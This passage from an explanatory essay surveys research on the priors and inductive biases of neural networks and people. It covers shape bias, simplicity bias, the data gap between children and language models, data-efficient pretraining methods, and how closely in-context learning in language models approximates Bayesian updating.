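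Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a finer 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping the edges. The table shows what share of their original accuracy twenty people and three networks kept. CLIP is a network that learned from pictures with captions.

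| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 relied most on the shapes of small parts, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks have no inherent bias towards texture. Still, smoothing the images reduced the network's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2%, so some of the original difference between networks and people remains. Modern training removed much of the difference on finely shuffled images. Part of that gain may come from training methods that mask patches of the image, which resembles the test.

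In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also criticise the original score, which is the share of correct answers that follow shape. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The researchers built a new test from pictures in which people could identify the shape or the texture more reliably. A basic ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. The new test presents each cue separately, so it measures how well a network can use each one. A network might still follow texture when the two conflict.

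Newer image models behave more like people. Every version of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 that Kim and colleagues tested had a shape bias, and CLIP matched people best in the study by Burgert and colleagues. Neither study covers the multimodal chat models of 2026.

All of these tests examine trained networks, so they measure a mixture of the prior and what the networks learned from their data. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on satellite images, it relied much more on texture, and when they trained it on medical images, it relied more on colour.

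### From simple features to complex ones

Networks may rely on a simple feature even when a complex one would work better in new conditions. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues reported that networks can ignore a complex predictive feature altogether when a simple one suffices. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of when more data changes this.

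They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description first specifies a rule, which takes L bits, and then supplies what the rule fails to predict, which takes an average of d extra bits for each of N examples. The ideal learner picks the rule with the smallest total,

L + Nd.

With few examples, the length of the rule dominates and a crude rule wins. As N grows, the errors cost more, and the learner switches to a more complex and more accurate rule. The switch from rule 1 to rule 2 comes at

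N = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂).

Suppose a rule based on background takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label unexplained, while a rule based on shape takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The learner switches to shape at 2,000/0.4, or 5,000 examples. A third rule, which takes 22,100 bits, might recognise which camera took each picture and use its owner's habits to predict every label exactly. The learner switches from shape to this rule at 200,000 examples. It therefore uses shape, the feature that would still work with new cameras and new backgrounds, only between 5,000 and 200,000 examples.

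In the husky example, the white-half rule misses nothing, so d₁ is zero and the switch never happens. More data helps only if it includes cases where the shortcut fails.

Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was a reliable cue, and its colour was a simpler but unreliable one. Every picture also contained a watermark that could predict the label well, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use it. In one setting, networks switched from using colour to using shape as the training set grew. In another, they switched from shape to watermarks, and did so later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

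Real networks switched gradually, while the ideal learner switches all at once. The test measures the length of a rule by how much data a network needs to learn that feature alone, so "simple" means that this kind of network can learn the rule from little data. The account predicts a network's behaviour but doesn't show that the simple rule is more likely to be true. A person who knew where the watermarks came from would ignore them however much data they saw.

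### Why should simplicity lead to the truth?

Calling a preference "simplicity" does little to justify it, though it can sound like a justification. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx). This family looks as simple as possible because it has only one adjustable number, α, yet a suitable α can reproduce any labelling of arbitrarily many well-placed points.

They consider several justifications for preferring simple functions but endorse none. One is to assume that the world is simple, which is a large metaphysical claim and hard to believe in general. Another is that the way people gather, classify and standardise data may leave simple patterns for a network to find. A more modest approach is to defend the preference separately for each kind of problem.

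The husky example is a problem for the appeal to data collection, because the way people took the photographs created a simple but misleading pattern. Knowledge about dogs and photographers justifies the person's choice of the dog rule, whether or not the rule is simple. Human priors need the same kind of defence, since "powers of two" is a short description only for someone who has learned some mathematics.

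### People as a standard

Tenenbaum's model fitted eight people closely, but it fits larger groups less well. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) compared several models with 272,700 answers to the number game that Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi had collected. On held-out sets of examples, the Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.66 with the share of people who accepted each number. A network trained first to imitate the Bayesian model and then on people's answers reached 0.81. The same network without the Bayesian stage reached 0.54, which suggests that its own prior was a poor substitute for the human one when it had answers to only 178 sets to learn from.

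After the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People largely missed "multiples of 6". The network trained on their answers behaved as if "even numbers" had a probability of 0.46, and also gave some weight to "numbers ending in 6", which 78 rules out.

A different prior explains little of the mismatch between the model and people. Lake and colleagues raised the correlation only to 0.67 by fitting a separate prior probability for every hypothesis, and to 0.78 by letting the likelihoods vary as well. So people either weigh evidence differently from the model or consider sets that the model leaves out.

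Other analyses suggest that people treat the evidence as weaker than it is. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), AI agents searched for better models of the same answers, and one model they found gives each example less weight than exact updating would. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) notes that after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people still find 24 somewhat plausible. If "powers of two" and "even numbers" start out equally probable, exact updating on those four examples leaves "even numbers" with a probability of about 1 in 4,800. Bazigaran and Sohn found that removing the size principle made the standard model match people's answers slightly better.

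Priors also seem to vary between people. Lake and colleagues fitted networks to the answers of 48 younger and 48 older adults who were learning to sort objects by shape, colour and size. Single-feature rules best described 17% of cases for the network fitted to younger adults and 5% for the one fitted to older adults. Participants had to remember earlier objects, so memory may explain part of the difference. People can also settle on a rule that is too simple. When the correct rule was "the largest blue object in the set", some participants accepted a blue object that was not the largest.

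Much of this criticism does not apply to Christiano's standard, because the standard describes a careful person who has taken in all the data and would not make these updating errors. Disagreement about priors is harder to remove, because two careful people can update correctly and still reach different conclusions where the data fail to decide, which is where the prior matters most. Critics of Christiano's proposal also object that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple statements. Its defenders reply that there is no better source of priors, and that people who judged a network's prior to be better than their own could adopt it.

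Seen from above, farmland and housing differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so a person who relied only on shape would discard useful evidence in satellite images. A network's prior can also suit a task poorly. Teney and colleagues found that standard ReLU networks, which are close to the best choice for sorting pictures into classes, do worse at predicting the class of the same pictures as a number. Using activation functions that allow more complex functions improved the results. Neither study compared the networks with people on these tasks.

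## How much extra data does the wrong prior cost?

A Bayesian learner whose prior gives the truth too low a probability needs a limited number of extra bits of evidence to make up for it. The number of extra examples this takes depends on how much information each one provides. Language models train on tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a person hears while growing up. People's better priors probably explain part of this gap, but nobody has measured how much. In small experiments, better training procedures have reduced the amount of data needed by a factor of about 4 to 13, depending on the baseline.

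### The cost in bits

If a learner gives probability p to what happens, its log loss is log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, as for a fair coin toss, and 3 bits when p is 1/8. Over a dataset D, the losses add up to log₂(1/P(D)), where P(D) is the probability that the learner gave to the full sequence.

For a Bayesian learner, P(D) is the sum of P(h) × P(D | h) over all hypotheses. No term in this sum is negative, so for the true hypothesis h,

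P(D) ≥ P(h) × P(D | h).

Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/P(D)) ≤ log₂(1/P(D | h)) + log₂(1/P(h)).

The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew h from the start. The learner's total excess loss is therefore at most log₂(1/P(h)) bits, however much data arrives. The guarantee for Solomonoff induction is the special case in which P(h) is 2⁻ⁿ.

Suppose one learner gives the true hypothesis a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and another gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The limits on their losses are 10 and 40 bits, so the second may lose up to 30 bits more. Making up this difference takes 30 examples if each provides one bit of evidence, meaning that it is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under the rivals, and 3,000 if each provides 0.01 bit.

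Correcting a prior that is a billion times too low can thus take little data. In the number game, each random power of two favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 3 bits, so ten examples would overcome odds of a billion to one. But photographs of huskies on snow provide no evidence against the white-half rule, so no number of them can correct a prior that favours it.

If a Bayesian learner needs a huge amount of data, either each example carries little information about the question or the truth takes very many bits to specify under the learner's prior. A network may also need more data because ordinary training only approximates Bayesian updating. The bound covers only the data the learner sees, so it gives no guarantee under distribution shift.

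### Words heard and tokens read

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child who grows up among talkative people hears about a million words a month. That makes 60 million words by age 5 and about 200 million by age 20, or up to 400 million by age 20 with regular reading. Where people speak much less to children, Frank's lower estimates are 6 million by age 5 and 30 million by age 20, but even these children can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

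*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the typical American child, who hears fewer than 100 million words before adolescence, with Meta's Llama 3, which trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Even though a token is often shorter than a word, the model had at least 100,000 times as much text. Some later open models trained on as many as 40 trillion tokens.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that leading models train on close to a million times as many tokens as a person hears and reads by adulthood. Patel assumes that people take in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens over that time, and that the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure and 200 trillion would be a million times, so Patel's estimate is at the upper end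 of a wide range.

These totals are not directly comparable, because a language model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a vast number of facts that no single person knows. Frank also points out that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help, and give models complex ones. But adults can do most of what the tests for language models require after seeing far less text.

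### Would a larger network need less text?

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, compared with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. This suggests that size might explain the gap. Patel answers with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model, which predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

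loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when the parameter term is β/α times the data term, or about 0.8 times with the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. An infinitely large network has no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.8 times as large for the same loss. Since the data term changes slowly with D, the network could reach that loss with about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to a factor of ten, which is far smaller than a gap of 50,000 or more.

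The formula comes from models that saw each text once. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that it fits poorly when models train on a small dataset many times. The formula implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for models of every size, but in their experiments larger models gained more. Additional parameters therefore help less when data are scarce, which makes size an even weaker explanation. These results cover only one way of training transformers, though, and a brain may not follow the same curve.

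### Evolution, experience and replay

Another reply to Patel is that evolution has already done much of the learning. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the leading models are terabytes. In Patel's view, evolution supplied something more like good settings and goals for learning, and the learning happens within a lifetime.

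A prior can be much shorter than a list of weights, however. The genome's three billion base pairs hold at most 6 billion bits, since each pair has four possible values. If a general-purpose Bayesian learner considers every possible set of built-in instructions, being given instructions of G bits can reduce its total loss by at most about G bits, by the same argument as before. Even 1% of the genome could then reduce the loss by up to about 60 million bits. At 0.01 bit per token, that corresponds to 6 billion tokens, or 30 times what a person hears by adulthood. The size of the genome therefore does not rule out a large effect, but the calculation does not show that evolution explains the gap, because the value per token is only illustrative.

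Experience before the task also affects how much data a learner needs. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years watching things move, whereas a network with random weights has to learn about roads and objects from the driving data. If the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, a twelve-year-old has received around 15 times as much information as 40 trillion tokens of text contain, though much of it is repetitive. Patel estimates total sensory input by adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so the comparison depends heavily on how one converts visual input into tokens.

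Patel's stronger objection is that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. That makes the volume of sensory data an unlikely explanation, although a blind child still learns about objects and people through touch, movement and conversation. Patel also argues that models need too much data even after their general training. Companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single office skill, whereas a programmer can learn another language without a hundred teachers.

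People may also learn more from each experience by going over it again. The brain appears to replay memories, and people imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 game-playing system, does something similar, using more computation so that it needs less experience. It learns a model of each game, plans with it and reanalyses old moves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games, but it did very badly on some games with rare rewards.

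Simply repeating text helps less. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models that reread their data with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token on its second reading was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes with small training budgets, and after about ten with large ones. If the first pass counts in full and each repeat counts half, five passes are worth three times the original data, and ten passes are worth 5.5 times. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) also found that the benefit levels off, both for repeated text and for paraphrases.

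Even if a tenfold saving from size and a fivefold saving from repetition multiplied together, a 50,000-fold gap would shrink only to 1,000-fold. The rest would have to come from better priors, richer experience, a better learning algorithm or the difference in what people and models learn.

### Hiding what players know about games

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a game. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, picks up a key and reaches a door, and they didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game to make prior knowledge useless, hiding particular cues but keeping the same structure and shortest solution. They recruited 120 new players for each version.

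| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As in the third row, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
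| Objects hidden among similar coloured blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these cues hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Players took even longer when dangerous things looked attractive and the key and door looked dangerous, so a misleading belief about the objects slowed them more than having no information did.

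General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Players lost more time when they could not locate the objects than when they could locate but not identify them. They also relied on the assumption that similar-looking things behave alike. When every cue was hidden, players moved almost at random and many gave up, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones. An agent that learned by reinforcement (trial and error guided by reward), with a bonus for exploring, needed about 4 million with either set. By this rough comparison, people's advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The pictures account for only a factor of two in that advantage, but people who saw the uninformative ones still knew that things fall and how arrow keys usually work.

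Further tests showed that the agent had a prior of its own. It slowed down by about half when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its convolutional network treats similar-looking things alike. Hiding the other cues did not significantly affect it.

Good priors can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

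### A learner that starts with objects and agents

Giving human-like assumptions to a machine tests the same idea from the other direction. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built EMPA, a program with a built-in assumption that games contain kinds of objects, some of which chase or avoid others. Each of its hypotheses describes how every kind moves, what happens when objects of two kinds touch, and which objects must disappear for the player to win or lose.

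Ten kinds of object allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ such descriptions, and EMPA gives them all the same prior probability. For a space of that size, the log-loss bound is about 125 bits. A uniform prior can therefore be very informative if it covers only sensible hypotheses. One collision can rule out most of the possible rules for a pair of objects, which helps explain how EMPA learns a game in a few hundred moves.

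Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by the number won per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. People were more than 100 times as efficient as DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, on 67 games and more than 10,000 times as efficient on 22. DDQN touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, whereas people and EMPA usually needed a few contacts.

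Every object in these games was a plain coloured block, so the players could not recognise a key or a monster, yet they still learned within minutes. This fits the earlier finding that knowing that objects exist helps more than knowing what a particular object looks like.

The prior is only part of the reason EMPA learns quickly. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and the games closely match the descriptions it can express. It also plans ahead and deliberately brings together objects whose interaction it has not seen. When the researchers replaced this exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN. The comparison also disadvantages DDQN, which is still moving at random during the first thousand steps, when people have usually finished. The results show that suitable concepts combined with planning are enough for human-like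 speed on these games, but not how much each contributes.

### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Changing the training procedure is an easier way to change a network's prior. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low a language model's loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, models overfitted. Their loss on new text rose after too many passes through the data, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

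The researchers then tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for each model size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. A fixed Gaussian prior would also require stronger weight decay when there are fewer examples. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew. A fitted curve predicts a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

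Kim and colleagues trained several smaller models from different random starting weights and combined their predictions, which worked better than training one large model. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles worked best when each member was trained with about half as much weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the best single model, so each member overfitted somewhat more. One explanation is that when several features would each be enough, a single network tends to rely on one of them, and different networks find different ones.

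The table shows each method's loss per token, in nats, and how much more data the standard method would need to match that loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best result | 3.75 | 1× |
| One regularised model, infinitely large | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Infinitely many tuned models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | not given |
| Infinitely many models, each infinitely large | 3.17 | 5.17× |

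All the losses except the first are extrapolations. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Their estimates suggest that a reduction of about fivefold would persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

An ensemble can be compressed into a single smaller model. Kim and colleagues used eight models to generate extra text, then trained one model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of real and generated text. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. It therefore had enough capacity for the better solution, but ordinary training on the same data had not found it.

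They also report a 17.5-fold saving when they trained an existing Llama model further on mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. But the larger run used the original settings. Tuning the smaller run raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, so part of the saving comes from comparing against a poorly tuned run.

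*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) collects many different models from a few training runs by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. After a warm-up, each new model is also trained to imitate the one before it. With 100 million tokens and models of 1.8 billion parameters, the method reached a 12.9-fold data saving over the nanochat baseline. A conventional ensemble had already reached about tenfold over the same baseline, so most of the gain did not come from the new method. Because the baselines differ, 12.9 and 5.17 are not directly comparable.

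Mandal and colleagues cite Solomonoff induction as their inspiration and call the weights they give the models a learned prior. But they choose these weights by testing the models on held-out text, so the weights depend on data and are not a prior in the Bayesian sense.

### Masked inputs

Hiding random words during training also helps when text is scarce. Researchers had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, could beat ordinary models trained on the same small dataset. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison using 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens. With weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had arisen because the ordinary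 model was too weakly regularised.

They then tested masking within ordinary training. The model predicts each next word twice, once from the intact text and once from a copy with some words hidden, and training lowers a weighted sum of the two losses. Like dropout, hiding words makes it harder for the model to memorise a passage by relying on an odd detail.

Masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317 when added to strong weight decay. It lowered the loss of a 72-million-parameter model by only 0.006, which fits the idea that masking mainly prevents memorisation, since larger models can memorise more. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Masking also lowered the loss on code, although they had tuned the settings only on web text.

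### Training on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, compares ways of training language models when the data is capped at 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 30 submissions to the first edition. According to Wilcox and colleagues, some of the best models came within a few percentage points of people at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

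For this skill, then, a network's prior need not require thousands of times more data. Larger models probably use much of their text to learn facts, reasoning and less common uses of language. Wilcox and colleagues caution that the models did not learn the way children do, and many passes over the same text may have made up for a weaker prior. Later rules limit the standard tracks to ten passes, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The model that won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025 changes which words it hides as training proceeds.

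*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* reports that new training objectives and architectures tended to work best, and that more computation did not always improve results. A new track let models learn from larger teacher models, which also produced good models. The student then needs less data, but its teacher has already learned from much more text. Researchers can also give a language network an explicitly Bayesian prior before it sees any text.

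All the models in the first challenge learned English, so the results may not hold for languages with a different structure. The 2026 edition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

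## Does pretraining on human text supply a better prior?

Pretraining on human text supplies a better prior for many tasks. A pretrained model has picked up much of what people know about objects, causes and one another, so it can learn a new task from far fewer examples than a network with random weights. But its prior reflects what people write, which is not always true. The model can also draw different conclusions from the same facts depending on whether it reads them in its input or learns them by being trained on them. Christiano also worried that a network that learns a better prior may contain a reasoner with goals of its own.

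### Starting from pretrained weights

Christiano's complaint about strange priors applies most clearly to a network that starts from random weights. Few people now build models that way, and most instead adapt a model that has already learned to predict text. In the husky example, such a model has learned from text that dogs inherit their breed from their parents and that snow has no effect on it. Learning this took trillions of words, but the model has this knowledge before it is trained on the first photograph.

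Fine-tuning adapts the model by continuing gradient descent from the pretrained weights on new examples. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the weights closest to its starting point that fit the new examples exactly, so the pretrained weights act like the centre of a Gaussian prior. If earlier training left the weights at (3, 0.5) and the model then trains on the usual observation, with input (1, 2) and output 5, it ends at (3.2, 0.9). It then predicts 3.2 for the new input (1, 0), whereas a model trained from zero predicts 1. The comparison with a Gaussian prior is looser for deep networks, where small changes to the weights can have wide effects, and fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes behaviour far outside it.

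The other way is in-context learning, which doesn't change the weights. The user puts a few examples of the task into the input, and the model continues the pattern. The examples are the data, and the prior is what the model would have predicted without them.

### How predicting the next token can teach Bayesian updating

Suppose a network trains on many sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A quarter of the sequences begin with three heads and a fifth begin with four, so after three heads the next flip is heads four times in five. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these frequencies, so the network does best by predicting 0.8. In general, the best prediction after k heads in n flips is

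(k + 1)/(n + 2),

which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives under a uniform prior over coins. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the general argument. Let P(τ) be the probability of drawing task τ in training, and P(x | τ) the probability that this task produces the sequence x. Across all tasks, x then has the probability

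ξ(x) = ∫ P(x | τ) P(τ) dτ.

The expected log loss of any predictor π exceeds that of ξ by the KL divergence between ξ and π, which is zero only if the two are equal. Predicting with ξ means averaging every task's predictions, weighted by the task's posterior probability given the sequence so far. A network flexible enough and trained for long enough should therefore predict like a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. This prior comes from the data, unlike the prior over functions that random weights define.

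The argument also implies that examples in a prompt can only update the prior learned in pretraining. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on coins with random biases, then tried to adapt them to just two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. After six heads in ten flips, the ideal probability of heads on the next flip is 0.76 for the two coins, while the rule for random biases gives 0.58. No prefix they tried made the networks predict optimally for the two coins, even when it consisted of tuned vectors instead of ordinary tokens. Fine-tuning all the weights did make their predictions optimal, which shows that fine-tuning can replace the prior.

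Text does not come labelled with tasks, but documents have topics and formats that a model must work out to predict them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call this hidden structure a concept. One concept might be a biography, in which a nationality usually follows a name. Given a prompt with several names and nationalities, an ideal model predicts

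p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

Each example shifts the posterior towards the concept the examples share. If every example is three times as probable under that concept as under its rival, five examples favour it by 243 to 1. But prompts don't look like ordinary documents. A biography, for example, rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the model still finds the right concept if each example provides more evidence about the concept than the odd format obscures.

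The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that the concept was part of it. A theory about the pretraining distribution alone also can't explain why, in experiments with artificial text, larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

### Networks trained on a chosen prior

The case for Bayesian in-context learning is strongest where researchers choose the distribution of tasks. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which train on artificial datasets drawn from a prior the researcher specifies. The network sees some of the examples in each dataset and predicts the labels of others. It can then make predictions on a real dataset in a single pass, without further training. When the prior was a Gaussian process, for which the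 exact answer is known, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match for a transformer on a different statistical problem.

The method now has practical uses. TabPFN, a network of this kind for tables of data, was trained on about 130 million artificial datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). Its prior consists of random causal models, in which some columns influence others. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a limit of 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns for TabPFN version 2.5, and a million rows for a competing model.

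A network trained on a set of tasks does not always behave like a Bayesian whose prior is exactly those tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on finite sets of linear regression problems. When the set was small, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian who expects only the training problems, but when it was large, they departed from that ideal and could solve new problems too. The departure was an improvement, because an exact Bayesian would have given the new problems a probability of zero. It presumably came from the network's own bias towards some functions over others. If so, pretraining adds to the implicit prior of the architecture and optimiser without fully replacing it.

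### Where language models depart from correct updating

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several small open language models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. These probabilities could be reasonable forecasts of text, since people may write "heads" more often than "tails", but they are poor estimates of how the coin will land.

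Showing the models example flips improved their predictions more than telling them the coin's bias. Three flips helped substantially, though even a hundred did not eliminate the error. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. In a test where the coin's bias changed halfway through, they also found that the models gave older flips less weight than recent ones. This would be a mistake for a fixed coin, but it is sensible for a source that changes over time, as the subject of a text usually does.

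Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found errors that are harder to explain by the prior. They showed seven open models up to 100 flips and compared the predictions with (k + 1)/(n + 2). The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. After 100 flips, any moderate prior over fixed coins should have lost most of its influence. However, the models were asked to predict the next flip, so the larger ones may partly have been choosing the more likely side instead of expressing its probability.

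Another test checks whether a model's beliefs change without new evidence. After three heads, the rule for random coins gives 0.8. If we imagine one more flip, the prediction becomes 5/6 after a head and 4/6 after a tail, and the average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is still 0.8. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested it on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predictions drifted as the models generated longer runs of imagined data, and the paper concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The test assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. A model that expects trends could fail it and still update correctly from its own prior, so the result may again reflect a prior learned from text.

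Some departures from Bayes' rule look more like human stubbornness. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged guilt from successive pieces of evidence. They discounted weak, late evidence that contradicted a strong early signal, even when told to follow Bayes' rule.

Newer models do much better on simple problems. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a set of labelled cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. With at most one feature per case, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they reasoned before answering. With five features, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors, mainly because their probabilities were wrong.

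The hidden rule in these problems depended only on how many features were active. When Sun and colleagues instead scored the answers by a rule that depended on which features were active, the errors shrank. The models' prior probably favored rules in which different features have different effects, as they do in most real data. Someone who doesn't know the prior can easily mistake its effect for bad updating.

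Fine-tuning can also improve how a model updates its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and see the user's choice after each round. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 2 9B matched an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations barely more often than chance. A version fine-tuned on the users' true choices matched them 69% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, matched them 84% of the time.

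The comparison is biased towards the second version, because it measures agreement with the assistant that version learned to copy. But the researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned versions, more accurately in the one that had copied the assistant. Transferring that version's internal beliefs to the other closed part of the gap. With unlimited data, the true choices should teach much the same behaviour. Early in a conversation, though, they depend on preferences that the model cannot yet know, so each one is a noisy training signal for what the model should believe.

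### The same facts in context and in the weights

If a pretrained model had a single prior, it should draw the same conclusions from a set of facts however it learned them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned the model on invented facts or put the facts into its input, then asked questions that the facts answer only indirectly.

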